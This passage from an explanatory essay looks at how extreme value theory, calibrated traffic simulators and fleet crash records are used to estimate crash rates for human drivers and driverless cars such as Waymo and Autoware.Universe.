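If the location is −3 seconds and the scale is 0.6 seconds, a shape of −0.10 makes the bracket at z = 0 equal to 1 − 0.10 × 3/0.6 = 0.5. Raising this to the power of 10 gives 0.00098, so the chance of a crash is about 0.001 per hour. The table compares three shapes, assuming the same traffic in all 8,760 hours of the year.

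| Shape | PET undercut in 1 hour out of 10 | PET undercut in 1 hour out of 100 | Crash chance per hour | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 1.79 s | 0.79 s | 0.001 | 8.6 |
| −0.15 | 1.85 s | 1.01 s | 0.0001 | 0.85 |
| −0.20 | 1.91 s | 1.20 s | 0 | 0 |

A negative shape parameter caps the values at μ − σ/ξ. At −0.20 the cap is exactly 0, so the model rules out crashes. With a shape parameter of zero there is no cap, and the model predicts 59 crashes a year at the junction.

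The three curves are almost the same for ordinary hours. Even the value that one hour in ten falls below differs by only about a tenth of a second between curves, and 100 hours of video would include only about one hour extreme enough to tell them apart. The crash estimate depends on the part of the curve where the analyst has no data, which is why *Simulating the Unseen* criticizes the method for relying on strong assumptions about the tail that are hard to verify.

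Block maxima also waste data, because an hour with three very close calls contributes only one. The alternative, peaks over threshold, uses every value x beyond a chosen threshold u:

Pr(X > x, given X > u) = [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

Here σ is the scale for the values beyond the threshold. With x = 0, the formula gives the chance that an encounter beyond the threshold ends in a crash. A threshold that is too mild lets ordinary encounters distort the curve, while one that is too strict leaves too few encounters to fit a curve.

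### How close the estimates have come

One of the best matches comes from a driving simulator. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (Cavadas, Lima Azevedo and colleagues, 2018) used data from 100 volunteers who overtook slower vehicles on a simulated two-lane road. They completed 1,287 manoeuvres and had nine head-on collisions. In 463 of the manoeuvres, the TTC to the oncoming vehicle was less than 1.5 seconds when the driver returned to the lane.

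The researchers excluded the collisions and fitted block maxima models to the 463 close calls, treating each manoeuvre as a block. They estimated a 1.95% to 2.02% chance of a head-on collision per close call, compared with an observed share of 1.91% (9 out of 472). For rear-end collisions, the estimate was about 0.33% and the observed share was 0.40%, though the observed share was based on only two crashes.

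The close agreement is partly luck, because nine crashes are compatible with a crash rate anywhere from 0.7% to 3.1%. The task was also fairly easy, because when about one close call in 50 ends in a crash, 463 close calls cover most of the range up to contact and the curve needs little extending. Even so, the shape parameter in an earlier version of the head-on model had a standard error of 0.05, which equals the difference between neighbouring rows in the table above.

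Cavadas and colleagues also found that men finished overtaking with less time to spare than women, and that including gender improved the head-on model. This suggests the method could rate drivers as well as roads, but nine collisions are too few to check whether the drivers with the worst scores also crashed more.

Crash rates are harder to estimate on real roads. Borsos and colleagues studied vehicles turning left across oncoming traffic, using two days of video from a junction in Minsk. They applied both methods to TTC and to T2, the expected time until the second vehicle reaches the point where the paths cross. T2 also covers vehicles that would narrowly miss each other.

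| Method | Measure and threshold | Estimated time between crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Block maxima | TTC below 3.5 s | 0.9 days |
| Block maxima | TTC below 5 s | 4.9 days |
| Block maxima | T2 below 2 s | 1.6 days |
| Peaks over threshold | T2 below 2 s | 28 days |
| Peaks over threshold | TTC below 4 s | 245 days |
| Accident records | | About 800 days |

The longest estimate is almost 280 times the shortest, for the same junction and the same two days. All these curves passed a standard test of fit to the observed encounters, so a good fit does not mean the crash estimate is right.

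The best estimate, one crash every 245 days, may be closer to the true interval than the crash records suggest. The records contain only five such crashes in 11 years, or about one every 800 days, but none of the five caused injuries, and people often don't report crashes without injuries. If the records missed 60% of them, which is NHTSA's estimate for American crashes of this kind, the true interval would be about 320 days. The 245-day estimate is still uncertain, because it is based on 48 encounters. Its shape parameter is −0.20, with a standard error of 0.12. If the scale stays fixed, raising the shape by one standard error gives a crash every six days, and lowering it by one gives no crashes at all.

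*Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* (2014) had the same problem with 4,189 lane changes on 29 stretches of freeway. Peaks over threshold again did better than block maxima, but the crash estimates varied so widely that the paper recommends comparing return levels instead. A return level is the score that a site exceeds once in a given number of blocks, like the values for 1 hour out of 100 in the example. It can be used to rank two junctions, but it isn't a crash rate. The return levels in the example run from 0.79 to 1.20 seconds, while the crash estimates run from 8.6 a year to none.

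Better ways of choosing the threshold help somewhat. Niu, Sayed and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-comparison of different extreme value modeling techniques*, estimated crashes at four intersections in Surrey, British Columbia, more accurately with a threshold that changes with conditions than with a fixed one. When they used only one measure, which of the two methods did better depended on the measure. Ali, Haque and Mannering (2023), in *Assessing traffic conflict/crash relationships with extreme value theory*, reviewed two decades of this work and listed the choice of extremes, the sample size and the choice of measure as open problems.

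### Do human ratios apply to driving software?

Borsos and colleagues repeat three objections to converting conflicts into crashes with a ratio. Crash counts are unreliable, the ratio is hard to keep stable when the conflicts differ in severity, and a statistical link between two counts doesn't describe how a crash happens. They also cite Åse Svensson's observations of pedestrians and vehicles, which suggest that the safety pyramid may be a diamond instead, with most interactions of moderate severity and few very mild ones. The shape depends on the type of junction, so one junction's ratio may not fit another.

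Extreme value theory partly addresses this problem. As Cavadas and colleagues point out, it does not rely on the fixed ratio and instead estimates risk from how much the scores vary at the site being studied. Also, because crash counts are unreliable, a weak correlation between conflicts and crashes may be due to flaws in the crash records rather than in the conflict data.

Driving software raises a further problem, because how many conflicts turn into crashes depends on how well everyone involved can evade. Through June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had 15 intersection crashes with a reported injury, 4% of the 404 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 88 and 169, or 52%. Without conflict counts for the same miles, nobody can tell how much of the reduction comes from having fewer conflicts and how much from escaping them more often.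 Either way, multiplying the human crash rate by a single correction factor would give a badly wrong estimate for at least one type of crash.

In a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did but were hit from behind only 40% less often, Smart Cities Dive reports. The driver behind is usually human, so the software's quick reactions do much less to prevent these collisions.

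An analyst could fit the curve to the fleet's own scores, since these already reflect how well the fleet evades collisions. This works as long as the fleet's crashes are more extreme versions of its near misses. Cavadas and colleagues state this assumption as a requirement that the process be smooth enough to extrapolate beyond the observed data.

Software can break the assumption. Suppose a fleet keeps a safe distance whenever it detects the other road user, and its hourly scores follow the curve with a shape of −0.20, which allows no crashes. Once every 20,000 hours, on average, it fails to detect someone and hits them. A 1,000-hour recording has a 95% chance of containing no such failure, and an analyst using that recording would estimate a crash rate of zero. At an average speed of 20 miles per hour, the true rate is 2.5 crashes per million miles.

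### Simulators calibrated to crash statistics

Another approach is to make simulated traffic crash as often as real traffic, then add the driving software and count the crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model of ordinary human driving and adds human error, because the model alone crashes too rarely or in the wrong ways. At each time step, a simulated driver has a small probability of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which can make the driver cut in dangerously or run a red light.

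They then adjust the probability of each kind of error until the crashes match the records:

simulated frequency of a crash type = sum over all errors of (that error's contribution to the crash type) × (adjustment factor)

A program chooses a factor to multiply the probability of each driver error, minimizing the total difference between simulated and real crash frequencies. If the simulation has one rear-end crash per million miles, all from drivers who ignore the car ahead, and the records have 1.5, the factor for that error is 1.5. The crash rate is proportional to the error probability only for small changes, so the researchers keep each factor between 0.5 and 2 and repeat the simulation and adjustment until the results stabilize.

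To test driving software quickly, the simulator uses importance sampling, as in the earlier cut-in example. It uses a criticality score to choose which vehicle should make a dangerous manoeuvre. The score is the probability that a human driver would make the manoeuvre multiplied by the probability that it would cause a crash. This is safer than converting the score directly into crashes, because the importance-sampling weights correct for how the vehicle was chosen. In theory, a poor score therefore slows the test but doesn't bias the crash rate.

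*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a simulated copy of Mcity, a test track at the University of Michigan. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Because the researchers had adjusted the errors to fit crash records, the match shows that the calibration worked but is weak evidence that the simulator can predict crash rates. A stronger test would be to calibrate the simulator in one city and predict the crashes in another.

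A simulation can produce the right number of crashes but the wrong number of near misses. Frequent short lapses and rare long ones could produce the same crash rate, but the short lapses would leave many more drivers time to recover. The published comparison covers only crash rates, crash types and road layouts, so it doesn't show which pattern of lapses is more realistic.

The software under test was Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. Over about 3,500 laps, its estimated crash rate was 3,010 per million miles, or one crash every 332 miles. This is about 1,000 times the human rate, even though the simulator gave the software every road user's exact position, so it didn't have to rely on sensors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation differs from real driving because it leaves out sensors and its simulated drivers are not fully realistic.

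The same paper shows that a collision-free record and typically long PETs in one situation can reveal little about crashes in another. At a marked pedestrian crossing, Autoware.Universe had no collisions in 150 runs. In 140 of them it waited several seconds after the pedestrian had cleared its path, though in six the PET was below 1 second. Where pedestrians crossed without a marked crossing, it hit them in 79% of the test cases.

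### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Autoware.Universe has no large fleet whose crashes could be used to check the simulated rate. Waymo has such a fleet and reports 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles through June 2026, 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, the rates are 0.29 for Waymo and 1.61 for human drivers.

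Waymo adjusts the human rates to match the parts of each city where its cars drive, and excludes freeways. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that last adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be lower, by 74%.

The IIHS study, released in July 2026, is a useful check because researchers outside Waymo decided which crashes to count. IIHS staff read each incident's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 64 such crashes happened in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure for a longer period.

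The fleet's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study isn't fully independent, since Waymo supplied the driverless mileage data. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that IIHS also judged federal monitoring inadequate for a large expansion of driverless cars.

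The table lists the simulated and observed rates. The rates are for different kinds of crash in different places, so only those within the same pair or group are worth comparing closely.

| Drivers | What counts as a crash | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated humans at Mcity | Simulated collision | 2.93 |
| Humans in Michigan | Crash in state records | 3.00 |
| Autoware.Universe, simulated at Mcity | Simulated collision | 3,010 |
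| Waymo, four cities, 2021–2024 (IIHS) | Police-reportable crash | 1.28 |
| Humans in the same cities (IIHS) | Police-reported crash | 4.06 |
| Waymo, five areas, through June 2026 | Reported injury | 0.67 |
| Humans in the same areas (Waymo) | Reported injury | 3.77 |

Nobody appears to have shown that simulated criticality predicts the crash rate of a driverless fleet. The calibrated simulator matches human crashes, but the driving software it was tried on had no fleet. Waymo and IIHS count real crashes but don't compare them with scores from simulation. A test would score several fleets or software releases in a simulator, publish the predicted crash rates, and later compare them with the actual rates.

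Comparing releases by their crash rates would take a long time. If a new release halved Waymo's rate of injury crashes, the old and new releases would each need to drive about 70 million miles to give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. For a 20% improvement, each would need more than 500 million miles, almost twice what the whole fleet had driven by June 2026.

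Comparing cities would be a quicker test, because Waymo has already driven the miles. Its injury-crash rate is 0.86 per million miles in Los Angeles and 0.67 in San Francisco, while the human rates are 2.49 and 6.71. Scaling the human rates would therefore wrongly predict that the fleet crashes 2.7 times as often in San Francisco as in Los Angeles. A simulator that predicted the fleet's actual rates from its behaviour in both cities would be more accurate than this scaling.
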